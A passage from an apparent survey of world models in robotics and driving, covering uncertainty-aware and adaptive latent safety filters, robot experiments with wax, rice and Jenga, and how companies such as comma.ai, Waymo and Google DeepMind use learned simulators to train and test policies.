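The filter can only avoid failures that the world model predicts. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that must stay out of a region it never entered in the recordings. When the model predicts what happens if the car drives in, the predicted images show the car jumping to a safe place elsewhere. A filter trained on this prediction will treat driving into the region as safe.

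Their method, UNISafe, adds a measure of epistemic uncertainty to the latent state. Several small networks, five in the robot tests, each predict a bell curve pₖ for the next latent state from the current one and the action. The uncertainty is

u = H( (1/K) Σₖ pₖ ) − (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ)

where K is the number of networks and H is an entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the spread of all the predictions pooled together, and the second is the average spread of each one. If every network predicts the same wide curve, as for a coin toss, the terms cancel and u is zero. If each predicts a narrow curve in a different place, u is large. The measure thus responds to missing data but not to chance in the environment.

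UNISafe then replaces the margin with

min( ℓ(z), κ·(u_max − u) )

where κ sets the scale. A prediction with u above u_max has a negative margin and counts as a failure. Since the recursion stays the same, the filter also avoids states from which the robot can't help ending up somewhere the model doesn't know.

Seo and colleagues set u_max by conformal calibration on held-out runs. This limits how often the filter flags familiar situations as unfamiliar, but does not guarantee how many wrong predictions the filter catches.

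The table compares the filters in a simulation where an arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three, across 1,000 starting positions. The filter in the last row measures uncertainty by the simple variance of the networks' predictions, which doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from missing data or from chance.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Neither | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
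| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with simple variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe prevented a third of the failures that the plain filter let through, but it replaced five times as many actions. With the simpler measure, it stalled in more than a quarter of the runs.

The Franka arm played Jenga, taking a block from a tower and placing it on top. The training data included 90 failures among 720 recordings. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences known to bring the tower down and let each filter intervene. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the plain filter and 8% with UNISafe, even though the plain filter had a stricter threshold to make the comparison fair.

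This is the clearest evidence that accounting for a model's uncertainty can prevent physical damage as well as missed goals. But the test replayed only failures, so it could not measure how often UNISafe would block a good move. Someone playing by remote control could still tilt and pull out blocks with the filter on, but Seo and colleagues give no counts for this. The tower was also arranged the same way throughout.

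If even the backup action is too uncertain, UNISafe makes the robot stop and wait for a person. In the Jenga set-up, a differently coloured target block didn't trigger this rule, but larger changes to the scene did. Stopping is sensible for an arm at a table, but not for a machine that has to keep moving to stay upright.

### Wax on a hotplate

Uncertainty doesn't help if the sensors never record the relevant fact. Kim and colleagues, who proposed the mutual-information test, built one robot experiment for each of their two gaps. One uses wax on a hotplate to illustrate the estimation gap, because a colour camera doesn't measure temperature.

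A robot arm holds a pan of wax on a hotplate and must lift it before the wax passes 72°C. The proposed action is always to leave the pan where it is, so only the filter can prevent overheating. The researchers trained Dreamer world models on 180 recordings in which the arm moved only up and down, then built a latent safety filter on each model and tested it in 20 trials.

One model received only colour images, and another received both colour and infrared images. A third received only colour images but had to reconstruct both kinds during training, so the robot needs no infrared camera after training. In the table, brightness refers to the wax in the infrared image when the filter intervened, and the limit is 0.75. The last column gives each model's score for predicting safety 16 steps ahead on held-out recordings, where 1 is perfect.

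| Input | Reconstructs | Pan lifted | Brightness at intervention | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | colour | 15% | 0.59 ± 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Colour and infrared | both | 100% | 0.70 ± 0.07 | 0.99 |
| Colour | both | 100% | 0.52 ± 0.21 | 0.94 |

The colour-only filter often intervened in time, but its backup policy then left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials. The rollouts suggest that this happened because the model wrongly predicted overheating. In 15% of held-out cases, the colour-only model predicted overheating when the outcome was safe, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared input. In one of the colour-only model's errors, the arm was lifting the pan. If a model predicts that the wax will overheat even when the arm lifts the pan, lifting it has little predicted benefit, so the backup policy may leave it in place.

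Reconstructing infrared images fixed the third model's backup policy. The model had apparently learned that lifting the pan cools the wax, but it still couldn't determine how hot the wax was. In the mutual-information test, its encoded images removed only 15% of the uncertainty about safety, compared with 22% for the first model. The third model therefore intervened at widely varying temperatures, and on average earlier than necessary.

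A filter that lifted the pan immediately every time would also have scored 100%, because no trial included a situation in which lifting was wrong. The researchers also ended a trial when the filter's own classifier signalled overheating, but a classifier that uses only colour can miss overheating. The result is convincing evidence that the backup policy learned what to do, but weaker evidence that the wax always stayed below 72°C.

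### Rice in an opaque bottle

The second experiment illustrates the prediction gap, because a colour camera shows a spill only once it has started. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and spilling more than five grains counted as a failure. One world model received colour images, and the other also received readings from a touch sensor on the gripper. An imitation policy proposed 16 actions at a time, and the filter replaced them with a fixed backup plan if the model's highest predicted chance of a spill reached a threshold.

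The researchers first recorded 50 spills with the filter off. The colour-only model had predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the action sequences that caused them. The model with touch made this mistake once. The researchers then used the 50 spills to calibrate each filter, aiming to let through 12% of spills, and ran 50 new trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one.

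| | Colour only | Colour and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated threshold | 2% | 24% |
| Full bottle: pours allowed | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle: pours allowed | 18% | 60% |

Both filters came close to the target, but the colour-only filter did so by rejecting nearly everything. It treated full and empty bottles almost alike, as expected from the same-latent argument, because the two situations look identical.

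One spill in seven may be acceptable for rice but not for boiling water. A lower target would have required an even lower threshold, and the colour-only filter was already rejecting any sequence with a predicted risk of 2%.

The diagnostic tests barely detected this problem. Touch scored far below colour images on the mutual-information test, which covers only the present, so an engineer who relied on that test might have left out the touch sensor. The 16-step predictions scored 0.988 without touch and 0.991 with it. The difference was clear only in the cases where the two models disagreed, where the model with touch was right about 75% of the time. Averages over whole recordings hide a prediction gap because most moments are easy to predict and few come just before a spill.

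### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

The filters described so far either accept an action or discard it completely, and the backup policy cares only about safety. In the Skittles task, this can leave the bag unspilled but also on the table. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, look instead for the smallest change that makes the action safe enough. Leaving out a small allowance for learning errors, their filter picks the action a closest to the proposed one that satisfies

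Q(z, a) ≥ α · Q(z, backup action)

where Q is the safety value of taking an action and then behaving as safely as possible, and α lies between 0 and 1. If the backup action scores 1.0, α is 0.6 and the proposed action scores 0.4, the filter moves to the nearest action that scores 0.6.

This works only if Q changes gradually, which it doesn't in earlier filters. Their margin comes from a classifier that jumps from "safe" to "failure", so almost all actions score alike until just before a failure. The researchers prove that the steepness of the safety value is at most proportional to that of the margin, and they penalize steep margins during training. The proof assumes that the sensitivity of the motion times the discount factor is below 1. Near obstacles, the sensitivity often exceeds 1, and the assumption then usually fails if the discount factor is close to 1.

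Q is also trained on actions from the task policy. Earlier filters learned mainly from the backup policy's cautious actions, so their estimates were poor for the actions they had to evaluate. On a Franka arm, 80% of runs finished the task safely, compared with 38% with a switching filter. Much of the loss in task performance that had seemed necessary for safety was therefore due to how the filter intervened.

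### Naming the constraint at run time

A latent safety filter's constraint is normally fixed during training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply it after training, as an image of something that must not happen. The filter treats any state too similar to that image as a failure. The researchers train the filter with random images from the recordings as constraints, so it learns to avoid whichever one it is given.

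Similarity between raw latent states also worked poorly here. In a simulated driving task, the filter's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on safe and unsafe states, was 76% with raw similarity. It rose to 94% after the researchers trained a small network to make similarity reflect the distance between the car's positions.

The researchers tested AnySafe on a physical arm that had to sweep chocolates across a table without pushing them into a forbidden area. In 30 replayed runs, the chocolates came closer to that area than allowed less than 2% of the time. For comparison, the researchers trained three ordinary filters, each for one fixed area. When the forbidden area lay between two of those fixed areas, AnySafe detected it and the ordinary filters did not.

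The method could be useful in homes, where nobody can list every constraint in advance. But each constraint has to be visible and resemble something in the training images. For example, the filter could not learn from a colour camera's images that the wax must stay below 72°C.

### Learning from prediction errors on the job

Like a penalty on disagreement, UNISafe misses errors that all its networks share. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, demonstrate this with a simulated car that reaches a slippery patch and suddenly moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks kept making similar predictions, u stayed below its threshold, and the car hit the obstacle.

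Their filter measures the error directly. At each step it compares the latent state that the model predicted with the encoding of the new image:

eₜ = ‖ zₜ − ẑₜ ‖

It then judges the next action by the worst safety value within a distance q of the predicted state:

V̄ = min V(z) over all z with ‖ z − ẑₜ₊₁ ‖ ≤ q

Adaptive conformal calibration sets the radius q from recent errors, up to a maximum taken from held-out runs. q starts at that maximum because there are no recent errors yet. On the slippery patch, the error jumped, which raised q and lowered V̄, and the filter steered the car away in time.

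Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a Franka arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed 20 successful and 20 failed throws with each filter in each of three conditions, for 480 runs in total. In familiar conditions, every filter rescued many of the throws that would have missed. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the plain latent safety filter rescued hardly any, but UNISafe and the new filter still did well. When the camera images arrived ten steps (about two-thirds of a second) late, the new filter rescued twice as many throws as the best of the others.

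In a separate simulation, an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When the timing was changed or the images were delayed, UNISafe had the fewest failures of all the filters but often stalled, because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar and handing control to the backup policy. Replays can't reveal this weakness, because a replayed throw continues regardless of what the filter does.

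Like other adaptive methods, the new filter can respond only after it detects an error. It also can't detect errors that never show up in the latent state, such as an error in the cart's position in the earlier example. Its formal guarantee is loose, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is. With the settings used on the robot, the theorem guarantees at least a 75% chance that the error exceeds the radius in no more than 45% of steps plus an allowance that shrinks as the run gets longer.

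### What a few dozen trials can show

These experiments count spills, fallen towers and pans left on a hotplate, so they come closer to measuring harm than most studies of world models do. Each has few trials, so the next table gives a 95% confidence interval for each failure rate, assuming independent trials.

| Trial | Failures | Range of true rates |
|---|---|---|
| Skittles, badly taught policy with filter | 4 of 15 | 8–55% |
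| Wax, model trained to reconstruct infrared | 0 of 20 | 0–17% |
| Rice, full bottle, either filter | 7 of 50 | 6–27% |
| Jenga, UNISafe | 4 of 50 | 2–19% |

Samples of this size can reveal a large difference between two filters, such as 8% against 82% in Jenga, or a clear problem, such as 17 failures to lift a pan in 20 trials. They are too small to show that a filter is safe enough to use near people.

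The ranges also apply only to the hazard tested. In every experiment, the researchers knew the hazard in advance, and in most they trained the filter on examples of it. With the M&Ms, a small change was enough to make a filter fail.

In all the robot trials, the proposed actions came from a person, an imitation policy, a recording or a fixed command, so the trials did not test a filter with a planner that searches the world model for actions with good predicted outcomes. Such a planner tends to exploit the model's errors, and a filter built on the same model may share them. An experimenter could test this by using the cross-entropy method to propose movements in the Skittles or Jenga task, keeping the same filter and counting spills or collapses as before.

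Cao and Bansal's study is the only one in this section in which a separate group tested the plain filter and UNISafe. Bajcsy is an author of all the other filter studies here with robot trials. More independent tests would help, but the main obstacle is still the number of trials needed. To show with 95% confidence that a filter fails less than once in 1,000 hazardous situations, a laboratory would have to stage about 3,000 of them without a failure.

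## World models in commercial robotics and driving

Companies can collect far more trials than a laboratory can. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles fully autonomously. But those miles do not test a planner that searches a world model, because Waymo uses its world model as a simulator. Most of the products described here also use the model to train or test a policy before deployment, so the model's errors affect driving or warehouse work indirectly, through the policy.

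### Choosing actions at run time

The Chinese carmaker NIO describes the commercial system most similar to the planners in earlier sections. China Daily's *World models new driver for auto autonomy* reports that the first NIO World Model, in use since May 2025, can simulate 216 possible scenarios and select the best path within 100 milliseconds. A car at 100 km/h travels 2.8 metres in that time, and more than 400 metres in the 16 seconds that V-JEPA 2 needed per action.

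It is unclear whether the cars run this search. ChinaEVHome's *Can NIO's World Model Compete with Tesla and Li Auto?* (2025) describes the foundation version as a model for training, not the one in the vehicles. Both accounts could be right if the cars run a smaller model distilled from the large one. A later version may not compare paths at all, since News18a reports that it outputs control commands directly, without generating trajectories. NIO has started updating more than 700,000 cars with a world-model release, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight. If those cars search predictions while driving, one wrong prediction can make them choose a dangerous path; otherwise, the danger comes from what the policy learned in training.

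*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a world model that encodes five frames from a forward-facing camera. A separate planner uses the resulting latent state to produce candidate trajectories. Xiaomi's researchers tested the system on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned trajectories in recorded traffic. The other cars in the recordings can't react, so the benchmark would not detect a lane change that forces another driver to brake hard.

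Several robotics companies use *world-action models*. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* defines these as policies that start from a pretrained world model or video model and learn to output actions as well. For example, Praxis-1, a 27-billion-parameter model from the video-generation company Runway, predicts video and actions together. This approach differs from that of a planner, which searches over candidate actions.

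Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 episodes of NVIDIA's RoboLab-120 benchmark. The next-best model listed, FLUX 3 Action, reached 42.9%, a gap small enough to be chance. O'Shei's *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics* (2026) reports that, on a partner's humanoid robot, Praxis-1 learned to handle warehouse planks from thirty minutes of examples and cleared a disordered pile six times out of ten. That figure doesn't show whether any of the four failures was dangerous. Runway's release describes no separate safety check, so anyone who puts the model on a robot has to supply one.

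1X, which makes the humanoid robot NEO, reverses the usual order of planning. Given an instruction and the current image, its video model generates a video of the task going as intended. An inverse-dynamics model then infers the actions that would produce the movements in the video, and the robot executes them. The system rejects videos whose movements the robot's body could not make. This check resembles the one Tian and colleagues added to a planner and probably has the same gap, because a movement the robot can make may still knock over a glass.

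### A driving policy trained in generated video

The most detailed first-hand account of training comes from comma.ai, which sells a driver-assistance system called openpilot. Its release notes, *openpilot 0.11* (2026), describe a driving policy trained entirely on generated video. The world model has two billion parameters and learned from 2.5 million minutes (about 42,000 hours) of driving.

1. The world model receives two seconds of a recorded drive, plus one second from later in the same drive.
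2. The policy chooses how to steer and accelerate, and the training program disturbs its actions and images with noise.
3. The world model generates the frames that would follow, and suggests the actions that lead to the later part of the recording.
4. The policy learns to predict those suggested actions.

The car then runs only the small policy, with no search through a world model. An error in the world model therefore can't directly cause a bad decision on the road, but it can cause the policy to learn unsafe behavior during training. If the generated parked cars tended to slide out of the way, the policy could learn to pass real ones too closely, and every car with that release would do the same.

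Comma.ai's earlier hand-coded simulators left artefacts in the images, and policies learned to "cheat" by using them. The company argues that a policy won't cheat as long as it is smaller than the simulator. Size alone can't be enough, because Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent was far smaller than its world model and still learned to make the model's fireballs vanish. A better reason to expect less cheating is that comma.ai's policy learns to copy suggested actions, whereas the Doom agent's training rewarded survival by any means. Comma.ai's training doesn't reward the policy for finding flaws, although the policy will copy any suggestion that is wrong.

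To look for mismatches with reality, the developers commanded the simulated car to move one metre left or right and compared its movement with that in an older simulator, which they treat as exact for this purpose. They also used a network to estimate the car's movement from the generated video, and found that the car followed commands much better after they changed how they generate frames. Both tests concern only the car's own path. In the WorldOracle benchmark, models predicted the robot's arm far better than the objects it touched. A driving model could likewise predict its own car's movement accurately but make errors about how other people react.

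Openpilot's safety checks compare values with fixed thresholds. These can block a violent swerve, but a gentle drift towards a cyclist may stay within all of them, so safety depends heavily on the driver's attention. As evidence of improvement, comma.ai reports that users of the test version now prefer the mode in which the policy also controls speed, but their preference doesn't show that the mode is safer. *comma.ai openpilot*, an outside overview, dates the release to 17 March 2026 and reports that openpilot's users have driven more than 300 million miles. Most of that distance must have been driven with earlier versions, so it doesn't show how safe the new policy is.

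Carmakers also use large world models in data centres to train the smaller models in their cars. KrASIA's *What exactly is a "world model" in smart driving?* quotes Mao Jiming of GigaAI, who estimates that a dataset with a quality of 60 out of 100 might yield generated data of only 55. The figures illustrate, but do not measure, how generated video inherits the gaps in its training recordings.

World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes reconstructing a real task as a simulation, varying the objects, clutter and physics, and training policies there without any real-world training data. To check how well the simulation matches reality, the company runs the same sequence of actions in simulation and on the robot, for example while two arms pack a box. This tests the consequences of actions directly, but only for the sequences the company runs.

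### Testing Gemini Robotics policies in Veo

A developer may release a dangerous policy if the simulator used to test it fails to show the dangerous behaviour. The most thorough check of a learned simulator against real robots is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict what four cameras around a two-armed robot would show. The policy uses the generated images to choose its next movements, Veo generates the images that would follow, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. A person then judges whether the task succeeded.

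The researchers compared these judgements with more than 1,600 trials on physical robots. They first tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, all similar to the training data. Veo ranked the versions accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated with the real ones but were consistently too low.

To measure the ranking, they used the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV). For each policy i, it takes the largest real difference in success rate R between i and any policy j that the simulator places on the wrong side of i. It then averages over all n policies:

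MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ ( |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator orders i and j wrongly, otherwise 0 )

Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 50% of the time in reality, and the simulator predicts 50%, 30% and 35%. The simulator ranks the last two in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 10 points, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.07. The MMRV doesn't reflect that the predictions are 15 to 30 points too low. A simulator with a low MMRV can therefore help a developer pick the best of several policies, but the low MMRV doesn't show whether that policy is good enough to release.

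The team then used an image editor to add one of four things to the scenes: a coloured cloth as a background, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects and ran the policies there too. For the policy that had done best in ordinary scenes, Veo correctly predicted that the toys would affect success least, the background more and the unfamiliar object most. The MMRV across these changes was 0.06, and the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86. Four unrelated pairs of numbers would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in seven, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. The videos also showed why the policy failed. When it was told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a more familiar banana.

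The safety tests used scenes that would be risky to stage. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that also takes images as input, screened generated scenarios and kept those that contained a hazard and an ambiguity, and where the safe response depended on both the image and the request. In one scenario, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" while a person's hand was nearby, and the simulated gripper touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it, which could break the screen. When the researchers repeated these scenarios with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

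These examples are good evidence that Veo can reveal real hazards before anyone gets hurt. The study doesn't report how many hazards Veo misses, meaning scenarios that looked safe in the video but turned out unsafe on the robot. Measuring that would require staging the scenarios that the policy passed in the video, as well as those it failed. The low predicted success rates don't rule out missed hazards, because a simulator can underestimate success on average and still fail to predict a particular kind of contact.

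Tests in a learned simulator will probably miss some unsafe actions. Choromanski and colleagues report that contact with small objects remains difficult to simulate, and show a video in which an object that wasn't there before appears while the gripper is handling something else. A pan left on a stove may do no damage within eight seconds, so a video of that length may not show the harm. Wang and colleagues add that the value of such a test depends on how independent the simulator is of the system it tests. If a policy and a simulator both learned from recordings without spilled water, the policy might tip a full glass and the video might not show a spill.

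### Other simulators for robots and cars

Runway found similar agreement between simulated and real results on different robots. Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*, ran eight policies for a Franka arm inside a video model and collected over 16,000 ratings of 1,450 simulated runs. The correlation with real results was 0.95 and the MMRV was 0.033. They describe this as a test of how well the method ranks policies, not of whether it predicts absolute success rates. The graders rated progress towards completing the instruction and did not rate safety.

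In a 2025 technical report, 1X said its simulator became more accurate with more data from robots acting on their own policies. This fits the WorldOracle finding that a model's reliability can depend on who or what chose the actions.

Waymo's simulator generates both camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the behaviour of other road users, and create events that Waymo's cars have rarely or never met, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. They can also replay a real drive with a different decision, for example to check whether the car could safely have kept going where it yielded.

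No recording shows how the other driver would have reacted to a different decision, so the simulated reaction depends on the model. If its simulated drivers give way too readily, an aggressive manoeuvre will pass the test. Waymo acknowledges that quality is harder to keep stable in longer simulations. It reports that a more efficient version of the model stays realistic, but its announcement gives no figures for how often simulated outcomes match real ones. Simulation is one of three parts of Waymo's safety approach, so the other two may still reveal a hazard that the simulator misses. Choromanski and colleagues cite GAIA-3, a driving model from the British company Wayve, as a parallel use of edited scenes to evaluate safety.

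### Why accidents are hard to trace to a world model

Wang and colleagues survey 163 works and distinguish evidence about predictions, plans, executed behaviour and sustained operation. Operational evidence would include how often people have to intervene, how quickly a system recovers, and whether an update makes it worse. They say a main limitation is that few studies follow the whole chain from a prediction to its consequences. Much of the survey's evidence on accidental failures comes from prediction errors and from behaviour in test tasks, and they warn repeatedly that such results don't give accident rates.

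The accounts by Waymo, comma.ai and Google DeepMind mention no accident caused by a world model's error. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because product announcements and research papers are unlikely to report such accidents.

The cause of an accident might be unclear even when the accident is well documented. Suppose a car hits a cyclist. The camera image may have arrived late, the encoder may have omitted the cyclist, or the model may have predicted that the cyclist would stop. The planner's score may have given too little weight to a collision, or the brakes may have responded slowly. Tampering with camera images or training data could also have caused the collision. Wang and colleagues assign a failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong, and point out that the collision alone isn't enough to identify that stage.

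Investigators would need different evidence depending on how the developer used the model. If the car planned by searching the model's predictions as it drove, they could compare the logged predictions with what happened, then rerun the planner with a corrected prediction to see whether the car would have braked. If the developer used the model only to train the policy, the car's log contains no predictions to compare. The developer would have to correct the simulator, retrain the policy and test whether the habit disappears, which would be expensive with a model as large as comma.ai's and 42,000 hours of video. If the developer used the model only to test the policy, investigators could recreate the accident in the simulator. If the simulated car passed the cyclist safely, they would know that the test had missed the hazard, but they would still have to find out why the policy drove into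 the cyclist.
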